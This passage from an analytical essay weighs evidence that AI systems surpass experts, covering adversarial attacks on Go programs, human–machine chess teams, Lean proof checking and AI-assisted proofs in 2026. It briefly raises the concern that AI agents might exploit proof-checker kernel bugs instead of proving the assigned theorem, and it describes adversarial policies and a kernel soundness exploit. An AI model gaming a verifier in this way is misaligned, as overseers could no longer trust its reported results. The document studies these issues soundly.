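| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
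| New program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All the attacks in the table use some form of the ring. The variations make little difference to a human defender, but a program that had learned to handle one of them often failed against the next. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot recapture. That attack won 91% of games at 512 visits, and *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that Pelrine also reproduced it by hand.

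The defences did make attacks require more computing. One new adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits against the version that had gone through nine rounds, but only 4% at 4,096 visits. Defending against any single known attack took little computing, but finding new attacks to train on took 18 times as much computing as training the defender. The cause of the weakness is still uncertain. The vision transformer results make the type of network an unlikely explanation, and Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which a program plays only against opponents that choose moves exactly as it does.

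Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar result for a fighting game, in which newly trained attackers won more than half the time against every program tested. Human testers also won fairly consistently with simple tactics, such as a defensive stance and well-timed low kicks. But the test did not show that these programs were better than the best human players, so it adds little evidence about superhuman systems.

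### Human–machine teams

Someone who cannot beat a program may still be able to improve its play. The strictest of the four standards for passing the experts requires that human help add nothing. Freestyle chess, in which entrants could use any mixture of people and computers, tested this directly.

The best-known event took place online in June 2005. ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) reports that two Hydra machines, with 16 and 32 processors, were eliminated in the main section. Later that month, a larger Hydra easily won its match against Michael Adams. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reports that the winners were two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, with national ratings of 1685 and 1398. They used three computers and beat teams that included strong grandmasters.

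Kasparov made the result famous in his 2010 essay *The Chess Master and the Computer*. He ranked "weak human + machine + better process" above a strong computer alone and, more remarkably, above a strong human with a machine and a worse process. A commenter quoted this sentence in *On the rapid proliferation of powerful chess software* (2010), a MetaFilter discussion. People have since cited this ranking as a general rule about working with AI.

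One tournament is too little evidence for a rule like that. Many teams entered, one had to win, and a knockout final involves only a few games. The amateurs also had several computers, so part of their advantage may have come from comparing the suggestions of different programs, which software could do without them. The event does show that the strongest machines could still benefit from help. So does a longer contest from the same period, in which Arno Nickel, a correspondence grandmaster who was free to consult other programs, beat Hydra in both games of a match that lasted about six months.

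The claim that process matters more than chess skill is weaker still. ChessBase (2006) reports that the Rajlich team won the third freestyle tournament, in July 2006. The team's leader, Vasik Rajlich, was an international master and had written Rybka, the strongest program of the time. His team had chess skill, technical knowledge and an excellent program, so we can't tell from its win which mattered most.

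By 2014 the advantage of teams was hard to see. In that year's Freestyle Battle on the website InfinityChess, human–machine teams won 53 games and programs playing alone won 42. Advocates of teamwork often quote these totals. If each of the 95 wins had been equally likely to go to either side, the teams would have won at least 53 about 15% of the time. The totals also aren't adjusted for each side's hardware or the number of games it played. In 2017 a program without human help won another InfinityChess event, ahead of every team.

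People therefore probably stopped adding measurable strength to engines between the late 2000s and 2017, up to a decade after programs passed the best unaided players. The date is uncertain because there were few tournaments and their conditions varied.

Correspondence chess's international federation allows players to use programs and gives them days for each move, but the great majority of games in recent world championship finals have ended in draws. This creates a ceiling effect, because if careful analysis with a modern program is enough to draw, a player who contributes real insight gets the same result as one who copies the program's moves. A fairer test would match teams of humans and programs against unattended programs with the same hardware and time, and would start from unbalanced openings so that more games had a winner.

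*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments outside chess that compared people, AI systems and the two together on the same task. People with AI help did better than people alone, but on average they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them helped where people were better than the AI system, but where the system was better, adding a person lowered the score by about half a standard deviation. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so they involve much weaker systems than today's.

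If a person replaces the system's answer in a fraction *f* of cases, and is right in a share *h* of those cases while the system would have been right in a share *m*, the team's accuracy differs from the system's by *f* × (*h* − *m*). For example, if the system is right 90% of the time and the person is right 70% of the time, overriding a tenth of the answers at random lowers accuracy by two percentage points. To help, the person has to pick out the cases in which the system is unusually likely to be wrong, and there are fewer of these as systems improve.

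*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024) reports a trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. The median score was 76% for doctors with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the doctors who worked without it. Many of the doctors had little experience with the system, so the trial doesn't show whether they had nothing to contribute or didn't know when to trust it.

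The same doubt applies to any team that does poorly. The result shows only that those people, working in that way, did not help. To show that nobody could help, a test must include people with the skill and incentive to find the system's mistakes. The freestyle tournaments had prize money and open entry, so they are more informative than most laboratory experiments. The best helper need not be the strongest expert. A novice who had learned to spot the ring attack could probably have improved KataGo's results against the adversary, even though KataGo would have beaten that novice in every normal game.

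### Learning from a stronger program

A program might beat an expert only because it calculates further and never gets tired. Having the program teach the expert can help distinguish this from an advantage in knowledge. Lessons cannot give the expert the program's speed, so if they make the expert better at new positions, the expert must have gained knowledge. For this to be convincing, the lessons must have caused the improvement, and the improvement should be measured by something other than agreement with the program.

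The largest study of the question, *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Minkyu Shin and colleagues, 2023), analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. The researchers used a strong program to compare the chance of winning after each move with the chance after the program's own choice. Human decisions became significantly better after programs overtook the best players. Professionals also played previously unseen moves more often, and those moves became more closely associated with good decisions.

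The obvious explanation is that professionals learned from the programs, but historical data can't rule out other causes. The measure is also somewhat circular, because a program judged the moves. A player who memorised the openings similar programs play most would score better without necessarily understanding them. Still, these programs are much stronger than people, so moving closer to their choices should usually mean playing better.

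Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, give a reason for caution about timing. They measured how far the unsettled areas of the board depend on one another in professional games from 1980 to 2026. When the score is high, one move can affect several groups of stones at once. The average score was fairly stable until it began to rise in 2008. It peaked in 2016–2019 and then stayed above its old level. Modern professionals are closer to strong programs on this measure than their predecessors were.

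The rise started eight years before AlphaGo, although its peak fits the idea that players learned from AlphaGo and its successors. Cerioli and colleagues link the start to the first programs that used a new search method, such as *Crazy Stone*. Those programs still needed large handicaps against professionals in 2008, so superhuman play cannot have caused the first part of the trend. A study that compared only the years before and after 2016 could wrongly attribute to AlphaGo a change that had already begun.

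An experiment can deal with timing much better by testing the same people before and after a lesson. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) took chess ideas from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess without any human games, and tried to teach them to four grandmasters. One was rated between 2600 and 2700, and the others between 2700 and 2800.

The researchers first looked for patterns in AlphaZero's network that accompany a particular kind of plan. They kept a pattern only if it helped to train another program and the network's responses to AlphaZero's games could account for it better than its responses to human games could. They then picked chess positions that illustrated each remaining pattern.

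In one position, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero's line first put the bishop where a pawn could attack it, then retreated it to the good square. The pawn's advance weakens the black king's position, so the extra bishop move isn't wasted. In one later variation, White can then sacrifice the queen and still stand better, but the sacrifice loses if the pawn hasn't moved. After seeing the analysis, the grandmaster called AlphaZero's choice "clever".

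Each grandmaster solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions and then tried new puzzles on the same ideas. Their scores rose from 0% to 42%, 33% to 58%, 25% to 42% and 38% to 44%. The percentages correspond to 12 puzzles per test for three of the players and 16 for the other. Together, they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. If all the puzzles were equally hard, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time.

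But the puzzles may not have been equally hard, as Schut and colleagues point out, and there was no control group. An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's, and the grandmasters might have improved just by learning to expect a quiet, odd-looking move. Some mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes on the final test but chose another, so the scores could also understate what they had learned. The experiment is good evidence that AlphaZero's games contain ideas that leading grandmasters overlook and can partly pick up. It doesn't show whether they won more games afterwards or how much of AlphaZero's lead those ideas explain. Knowledge too strange for a grandmaster to absorb from a few examples would not have raised their scores.

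Pelrine's success against KataGo is the clearer case of learning from a machine. Pelrine learned a specific method that strong players had not known, then used it in full games, where the rules decided the winner. The method came from an adversarial program that loses to amateurs, so experts can learn something new about their field from a machine that is no better at it than they are.

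## What does a computer-checked proof establish?

Mathematics is also a checkable domain, because software called a *proof assistant* can check every step of a proof written in a formal language. The proof assistant mathematicians use most is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft. Once Lean has accepted a proof, it no longer matters whether a professor or an AI model wrote it. Readers still have to work out exactly which theorem the proof proves, and that can be surprisingly hard.

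### How a proof assistant works

The *formal statement* is the theorem as written in the proof assistant's language. The formal proof is the complete chain of steps that leads to it from definitions and axioms. In Lean every statement is a *type*, in roughly the sense that "whole number" is a type, and a proof is an object of that type. To check a proof, Lean confirms that the object really has the type its author gave it. There are three stages:

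1. The author, who may be a person or an AI system, writes the statement using definitions from a library. Lean's main library, Mathlib, has more than 100,000 definitions and nearly 300,000 theorems, according to Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*.
2. The author writes the proof, often as short commands such as "simplify", and a large program fills in the details.
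3. A smaller program, the *kernel*, goes through the expanded proof and checks that every step follows one of Lean's fixed rules.

If the program in the second stage or an AI system makes a mistake, the kernel should reject the result, so readers need to trust only the kernel and its rules. Lean can also list the axioms a theorem depends on. Ordinary proofs use at most three standard ones. An author can add a new axiom, or write "sorry" to skip a step, but either will appear in the list.

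Lean's rules come from type theory, whereas most mathematicians regard set theory as the foundation of mathematics. For reassurance, Hales points to a 1997 paper in which Benjamin Werner showed how to translate set theory into a type theory like Lean's, and how to translate back if the set theory includes extra assumptions about very large infinite sets. Bresolin and Mamino (2026) show in *Reflections on Trusting Lean* that Lean can prove a statement about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers if and only if the extended set theory can. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to a statement of this kind, so a mathematician who accepts the extended set theory has no reason to doubt Lean's logic there.

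### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Lean's functions must have a value for every input. Where mathematicians would leave an expression undefined, Mathlib fills in an arbitrary value. For example, 1/0 equals 0, and so does 2 − 3 in the natural numbers, which can't go below zero. The convention saves a lot of work. *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) gives the example of the rule (a + b)/c = a/c + b/c, which holds for every c, so nobody has to prove first that c isn't zero.

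Lean also accepts proofs of some statements that are false in ordinary mathematics. Suppose someone wants to know whether 1/x can ever equal zero, and writes "there is a real number x with 1/x = 0". Lean accepts a one-line proof that takes x = 0, because it defines 1/0 as 0. It also accepts a proof that some natural number other than 3 solves n − 3 = 0, since it defines 2 − 3 as 0 for natural numbers. The kernel correctly accepts both proofs, because the statements are true of Lean's division and subtraction, which aren't quite the operations the author had in mind.

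This convention could have made the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis false. The hypothesis is that the zeta function, ζ(s), equals zero only when s is −2, −4, −6 and so on, or has real part 1/2. Mathematicians leave ζ(1) undefined, but Lean requires it to have a value. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, recall that Loeffler's first version of the statement did not exclude s = 1. If the arbitrary value there had been zero, the statement would have been trivially false. The value turned out to be about −0.977, and Mathlib's statement now excludes s = 1 anyway. *The Shape of Math To Come* describes a hypothetical case in which the value is zero and an AI system announces a disproof of the Riemann hypothesis that amounts to ζ(1) = 0 but is far too long for anyone to read.

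### Earlier computer proofs

Long before AI systems wrote proofs, computers were doing mathematics that nobody could do by hand. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to give neighbouring countries different colours on any map. They reduced the problem to nearly 2,000 configurations, each of which a computer checked.

The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem, which Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek solved in 2016, needed far more checking. The problem is whether every positive whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all have the same colour. This is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825. There are more than 10²³⁵⁵ ways to colour the numbers up to 7,825, and the researchers' program ruled them out in large groups. The computation took about two days on 800 processor cores, and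 the proof filled almost 200 terabytes.

Hales's own 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture also relied on long calculations. The conjecture is that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. The referees reported that they were 99% certain of the proof but couldn't check all of it. Hales and a large team then wrote a formal proof of about 500,000 lines, which took about 20 work-years.

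In all these examples people found the argument, and computers handled more cases than people could. The Robbins problem allowed a closer comparison with mathematicians. The problem, open since the 1930s, was whether three particular equations are enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of *and*, *or* and *not*. In 1996, after about eight days of searching, William McCune's program EQP found a proof short enough for people to follow. On this one problem EQP did better than every expert who had tried it. But it could only derive equations from other equations, and Steve Winker had already shown that proving a simpler equation would be enough to solve the problem. EQP's success was therefore little evidence about problems that nobody had yet reduced to this kind of search.

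### Buzzard's four questions

AI systems can now turn written mathematics into formal proofs with little human labour. Hales reports that Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took 11 days and ran to 13 million lines of Lean. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. The following month Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, set out four questions to ask about such code in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

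1. Does the formal statement match the theorem in the paper?
2. Does the code compile, so that Lean gets through all of it without errors?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does the proof exploit a bug in the kernel?

A person usually has to check that the formal statement matches the intended theorem. Buzzard gives a short version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would soon notice that mistake, since nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous, because the computer will still accept the proof.

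How much a person has to read varies enormously. The Riemann hypothesis takes one line on top of Mathlib's definitions. The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of all finite groups. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked the most intricate of these carefully. Buzzard considers the fact that Axiom's system proved the statement to be by far the strongest evidence that it is right. The proof is good evidence against some errors, because a wrongly defined group would probably leave a gap in the list and make the theorem false, but it doesn't rule out a list that includes too much.

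About 290 theorems in OpenAI's release came with Lean code, but in around 38 of those cases (13%) the code does not state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper's main result is Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but its code proves only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never said that the code covered the main theorems, and incomplete code doesn't make a paper wrong. Still, counting all 290 as machine-checked would overstate the total by about 15%, even if the rest passed every test. Buzzard had no reason to expect failures, but nobody had yet run the tests systematically.

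The third question helps find subtler problems. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that an author can name a different statement TheRiemannHypothesis, or redefine the natural numbers so that an easy theorem looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. To guard against this, someone writes the intended statement in a separate file that uses only Mathlib, and a comparison tool checks that the code proves exactly that statement.

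### When the kernel was wrong

The fourth question became urgent on 25 July 2026, when Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that if you start from any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. The disproof was invalid, but Lean's kernel accepted it.

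*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (De Moura, 2026) explains that when the kernel processed a certain kind of nested definition, it dropped some of the definition's parameters before checking them. Someone writing a proof could hide an invalid expression in those parameters and use it to prove a contradiction, from which any statement follows. Three days after Kumar's post, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of a contradiction, and Lean's developers had a fix within an hour.

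Lean users normally guard against such bugs by running a second, independently written checker. Kumar's file also got past a week-old version of nanoda, the main second checker, because that version had a different bug. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. De Moura's account, published two days later, describes some. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI system to look for more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught every one the system found. These came from deliberate testing, though, not from a proof that anyone had put forward as real. Release notes from Lean (2026) list three more such bugs that AI testing had found by September.

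The developers then built a checker, con-leche, with a proof of its own reliability. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote both under Joachim Breitner's supervision, according to de Moura (2026) in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. The proof shows that con-leche can't accept a contradiction if set theory is consistent. This is slightly circular, because Lean's official kernel checked the proof. But a false theorem could get past con-leche only if a kernel bug had invalidated that proof, or if the software that runs con-leche was faulty. To reduce the second risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, producing a second checker called con-ron.

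People also worried that AI systems might look for kernel bugs instead of proving what they were asked to prove. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports not having seen an AI agent try this without being told to.

### Checking the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician employed by Anthropic, produced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis through months of work with Claude. He released it on 20 November 2026 as about 17 million lines of Lean, with no written paper. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared full confidence in the proof and went through Buzzard's questions one by one.

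The formal statement was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had examined it, so Alpöge and Claude could not have made it easier to prove. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is the one stated in Mathlib. Lean's kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several independent checkers all accepted the proof. They worked from an exported copy that contained only data, so malicious code in the original files could not have interfered.

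Checking was quick once someone had compiled the files. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports 28 minutes for nanoda and just over three minutes for con-leche on powerful machines. The copies of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean couldn't handle one definition in the proof and gave no verdict, but a newer version of con-leche accepted it. *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (Schiller, 2026) reports that compiling everything took 52 hours on a modest machine with 20 cores.

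Schiller was responding to a critic, Nielsen, who had argued that the proof was empty. The code defines a geometric condition used in the proof as simply "true", so everything satisfies it. Schiller traced the nearly 1.5 million definitions, theorems and other items behind the result and confirmed that the trivial condition is among them. But a trivial step doesn't invalidate a proof. Schiller gives the example of a certificate with two entries, "true" and "5 = 2 + 3". The second entry still proves that 5 = 2 + 3, even though the first is worthless. To reject the theorem, a critic would have to show that the statement is wrong, that something bypassed the kernel, or that the checking software is faulty.

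On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released a rewritten proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran six kernels on the rewrite, and it passed all six. The rewrite is based on the original, so it isn't independent evidence for the mathematics, but a proof that passed only because of an obscure kernel bug would probably have stopped passing after so much rewriting. The rewrite also shows that line counts are a poor measure of how much mathematics a formal proof contains.

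A proof written without AI appeared on the same day as Alpöge's and had a different reception. Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted the 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that the mathematician Brian Conrad had been reading the draft for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it.

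### What an accepted proof leaves open

A Lean check confirms a theorem, but it may not confirm the written proof that comes with it. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultra to translate into Lean a flawed proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1), but the model returned a correct Lean proof. OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, has a similar mismatch. One estimate in the paper requires control of four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version requires five. The Lean code proves the main theorem, but it doesn't show that the paper's own estimate is right.

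Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can faithfully translate every possible mathematical text, including the most ambiguous. A careful reader can still compare an ordinary paper with its code, as Bastounis and colleagues did.

A check also doesn't show that a theorem is new. The kernel would check a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s, in the same way as a first proof of the Riemann hypothesis. For a less famous result, somebody has to search the literature. The files also don't show who had the ideas, because a human–machine team and an AI system working alone could produce identical code. Nor do they record failed attempts or the computing used in the search, so nobody can work out a success rate or a cost from them.

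People may also be far from understanding a proof that every checker accepts. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) value formal proofs mainly for the further mathematics that people can do with them, and they expect little lasting use from the 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem. They concede that the check itself mattered for Navier–Stokes, because the written proof was mostly incomprehensible.

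On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Tao ranked three new AI-assisted results by how well people had digested them and put the Riemann proof last (*Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Experts had accepted the theorem before anyone could follow the whole argument. Two days after the announcement, Rubinstein had a 265-page draft, written with the help of three AI systems, that tries to explain the proof in more classical terms. The draft derives the hypothesis from one main inequality, then reduces that inequality to thirteen assumptions, none of which it proves outright.

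## Which mathematical discoveries show AI reaching past mathematicians?

A correct proof settles a theorem, but it doesn't show how the system that found it compares with mathematicians. A problem can stay open for fifty years because it is hard or because nobody bothered with it. Five questions help to work out what a single result shows:

1. Was it new?
2. How hard had people tried to get it?
3. How much did people contribute?
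4. Does the problem matter?
5. Does the method go beyond known techniques?

If the answer was already in print, the system may only have found or remembered it. For a new result, which of the four standards the system can meet depends on how hard mathematicians had already tried to get it. Solving a problem that few people have tried may take no more than a typical expert's ability. If the best teams in the field have tried for decades, whoever solves it has passed the expert frontier on that problem. When an expert supplied essential ideas, the achievement belongs to a human–machine team. Important problems attract strong mathematicians, so a problem's importance is partly a sign of how much effort has gone into it. A system can pass the frontier without an original method, but the method's originality affects what else the system might be able to do.

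No single result can meet the fourth standard, under which human help adds nothing, because testing that requires comparing the system alone with the same system working with people.

### Search with an automatic scorer

The first widely noticed discoveries came from systems that searched for better examples and scored them automatically. In FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in December 2023, a language model writes short computer programs, and a separate program runs each one and scores its output. The highest-scoring programs go back to the model, which uses them to write new ones. The researchers tried this on cap sets. A cap set is a collection of points in an *n*-dimensional grid, where each coordinate is 0, 1 or 2, with no three points on a line. Lines that wrap around the edges count. In eight dimensions, the largest known cap set had 496 points, and FunSearch found one with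 512.

Mathematicians had studied cap sets for decades, often with computers, so FunSearch passed the best human experts on the narrow task of finding a large cap set in eight dimensions. But people chose the problem, wrote the scoring program and supplied an outline for the model to complete.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) used stronger models and longer programs. Its best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the 49 needed when Volker Strassen's 1969 method is applied twice. Methods from around 1970 already needed 48 or fewer when the entries are ordinary numbers, but they fail when the entries are themselves matrices, and fast methods for large matrices need that case. For methods that work in that case, AlphaEvolve beat a record that experts had failed to improve for more than fifty years, so it too met the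 third standard on a narrow task.

Both systems depend on a program that scores each attempt finely enough to detect small improvements. Cap sets can be scored by size, but there is usually no way to score a partial proof.

### The first Erdős problems

Language models then began to answer open questions directly. Many of these questions came from Paul Erdős, a twentieth-century Hungarian mathematician who posed thousands of problems. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester collects them on a website. Several of the models' early solutions were already known. In 2025 OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but the answers were already in print, as Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) recounts. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price posted a model's solution to Problem 333, which is about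 sums of sets of whole numbers. A few hours later another user found that Erdős had settled it himself in 1977, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*.

Their next attempt succeeded, on Problem 728, which is about when one product of factorials divides another. By 4 January 2026 the pair had a solution from GPT-5.2 Pro, and nobody could find an earlier one. Barreto is an undergraduate at Cambridge, and Price left college without finishing. Price admits that he doesn't know enough mathematics to verify such solutions, so the ideas almost certainly came from the model. The pair contributed mainly through how they prompted it. The model made little progress when they told it that a problem was unsolved, so they made the problem sound easier than it was.

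The result on Problem 728 was new, but there is little sign that leading mathematicians had worked hard on the problem, so it supports only the first standard. The evidence is better for Problem 1196, which asks how large a set of whole numbers can be if none of them divides another. Price and Barreto published its solution in May 2026 with specialists including Terence Tao and Jared Duker Lichtman. Lichtman had proved a different Erdős conjecture about such sets in 2022. Experts had therefore studied the area closely, though this doesn't show how long any of them had spent on this question.

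### The unit distance problem

In 1946, Erdős posed the unit distance problem: if you place *n* points on a plane, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? Points spaced one unit apart in a row give *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives nearly 2*n*. Erdős knew that with a carefully scaled grid, the number of pairs grows slightly faster than any fixed multiple of *n*. He conjectured that no arrangement does much better. For any exponent above 1, such as 1.01, he expected the number of pairs to stay below *n* raised to that exponent once *n* is large enough.

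On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample. It shows that, for some fixed exponent above 1, there are arrangements of arbitrarily many points that exceed it. The construction uses algebraic number theory, a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. The paper names OpenAI as its only author. OpenAI also asked nine leading mathematicians to write a companion paper. In it, Tim Gowers, a Fields Medal winner, judged that the proof would have deserved a place in the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, if a person had written it, and that no earlier AI proof had come close to that level.

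OpenAI chose these commentators, but other mathematicians' later work provides independent evidence. Soon afterwards, four mathematicians, including Bloom, used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture. Erdős conjectured that for any set of *n* numbers, either the number of different sums of two members or the number of different products of two members must be nearly as large as *n*². For example, the numbers from 1 to *n* have few different sums but many different products, and the powers of 2 have the reverse. The four mathematicians found sets of real numbers for which neither count is that large, but the question is still open for whole numbers.

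The unit distance result is the first in this series in which an AI system passed the expert frontier on a famous problem. Its main weakness as evidence is that most experts believed the conjecture. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* notes that few people had looked for a counterexample, and that several experts would have considered a proof much richer. Eighty years of effort had gone mostly in the wrong direction. That makes the counterexample less impressive as a feat of technique, but deciding whether to seek a proof or a counterexample is part of solving a problem. People were still able to improve on the model's work, strengthening the result substantially within weeks, and the companion paper contains a simpler version of the proof.

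### The Riemann hypothesis, from August to November

The Riemann hypothesis concerns infinitely many zeros of the zeta function. Mathematicians know that these zeros all lie in the strip where the real part is between 0 and 1, and the hypothesis is that they are all on the strip's middle line. The further a zero is from that line, the more irregular the primes can be. Three results in 2026 were about where these zeros lie.

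In August, Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had been prompted to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis and had improved a related result instead. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros lie on the line where the hypothesis places all of them, and Claude raised this to 67.2%. The work took 54 hours over three days, in a conversation between one person and a coordinating copy of Claude. Anthropic says the coordinator gave written briefs to other copies, which did nearly all the mathematics. In each brief, the coordinator asked for a test on a function similar to zeta for which the hypothesis is known to fail, because an argument that also "proved" the hypothesis for that function had to contain a mistake.

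The new percentage was an advance on a problem specialists had worked on for decades, but even 100% would not have proved the hypothesis. Infinitely many exceptions can still make up 0% of the total, as square numbers do among whole numbers. The number theorist James Maynard told Scientific American that he saw no pathway from these approaches to the Riemann hypothesis. The November proof took a different route, so it doesn't contradict his view.

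The *quasi-Riemann theorem* came next, among 377 results that OpenAI announced on 6 October. It rules out zeros with a real part above 7/8. The zeros are symmetric about the middle line, so none of those in the strip has a real part below 1/8 either. Previously, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a region near the edge of the strip that narrows further up, and they knew of no fixed limit below 1. The theorem also limits the error in the usual estimate for the number of primes up to *x* to about *x* to the power 7/8, leaving out smaller factors. The full hypothesis would reduce that limit to about √*x*. For *x* = 10⁴⁰, the two limits are about 10³⁵ and 10²⁰.

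In Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), Lichtman calls the proof the most significant achievement of AI in mathematics so far "by quite a margin". Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University pointed out that most consequences of the Riemann hypothesis already follow from the weaker quasi-Riemann hypothesis. The proof relies partly on techniques that Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn pioneered. Within two weeks, they and other number theorists had begun to work through the proof. They had expected one to require new concepts, but found that this one combined familiar ideas.

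This is unusually direct evidence about how AI compares with the best mathematicians, because the people best placed to find the proof had invented some of its tools and still not found it. OpenAI's results also included two different proofs of the theorem, which makes luck a less plausible explanation. Almost all the October results came from a simple prompt, so probably nobody guided the model through the argument.

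The full Riemann hypothesis followed in November, with much more human guidance. Levent Alpöge's route begins with a counterpart of the hypothesis for number systems built from polynomials, which André Weil proved in 1948. In 1969 Sergei Stepanov found a more elementary argument, which uses the fact that a polynomial of degree *d* has at most *d* zeros, counting repeats. If the polynomial vanishes *m* times at each of *N* points, then *N* is at most *d*/*m*, so a larger *m* gives a tighter limit.

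Mathematicians check whether a polynomial has repeated zeros by differentiating it. Nobody had a useful equivalent for whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude replaced repeated zeros with a chain of *theta lifts*, constructions that carry an object through larger and larger groups of symmetries.

Michael Rubinstein's outline, as summarised by Novaknown, starts from Pafnuty Chebyshev's old idea that a number's size limits how many primes can divide it. For example, there are 184,756 ways to choose 10 things from 20. That number is divisible by every prime between 10 and 20, but it is too small to have more than five factors above 10, so there are at most five primes in that range (in fact there are four). In the new proof, the benefit of the chain grows in proportion to the number of lifts, *m*, while the losses grow as *m*². Roughly, the argument can tolerate losses of about *x*, so *m* can be as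 large as √*x*. Dividing *x* by √*x* then leaves an error of about √*x*, as the Riemann hypothesis requires.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of who did what. Alpöge was trying to combine two ideas in a simpler "toy" setting and steered the work towards a similar situation for the hypothesis itself. From then on Claude did far more, including suggesting a chain of √*x* lifts. Alpöge's timeline for the proof covers about six weeks, from an OpenAI result on 6 October to 16 November, though he and Claude had worked together on other mathematics for months.

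The result is clearly new and important, and mathematicians had tried to prove the hypothesis since 1859. Alpöge and Claude therefore passed the expert frontier as it stood before mathematicians had such systems, but they did so as a human–machine team.

### The invariant subspace problem

An operator is, roughly, a rule that moves the points of a space while keeping straight lines straight and the origin fixed. In a finite-dimensional space with complex coordinates, every operator maps at least one line through the origin into itself. Mathematicians use such lines to break a complicated operator into simpler parts.

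The invariant subspace problem concerns Hilbert space, which has infinitely many dimensions. Its points are infinite lists of complex numbers whose squared sizes add up to a finite total. The question is whether every operator that stretches distances by at most some fixed factor must map some closed subspace into itself, apart from the origin alone and the whole space. ("Closed" means that the subspace contains the limits of its own sequences.)

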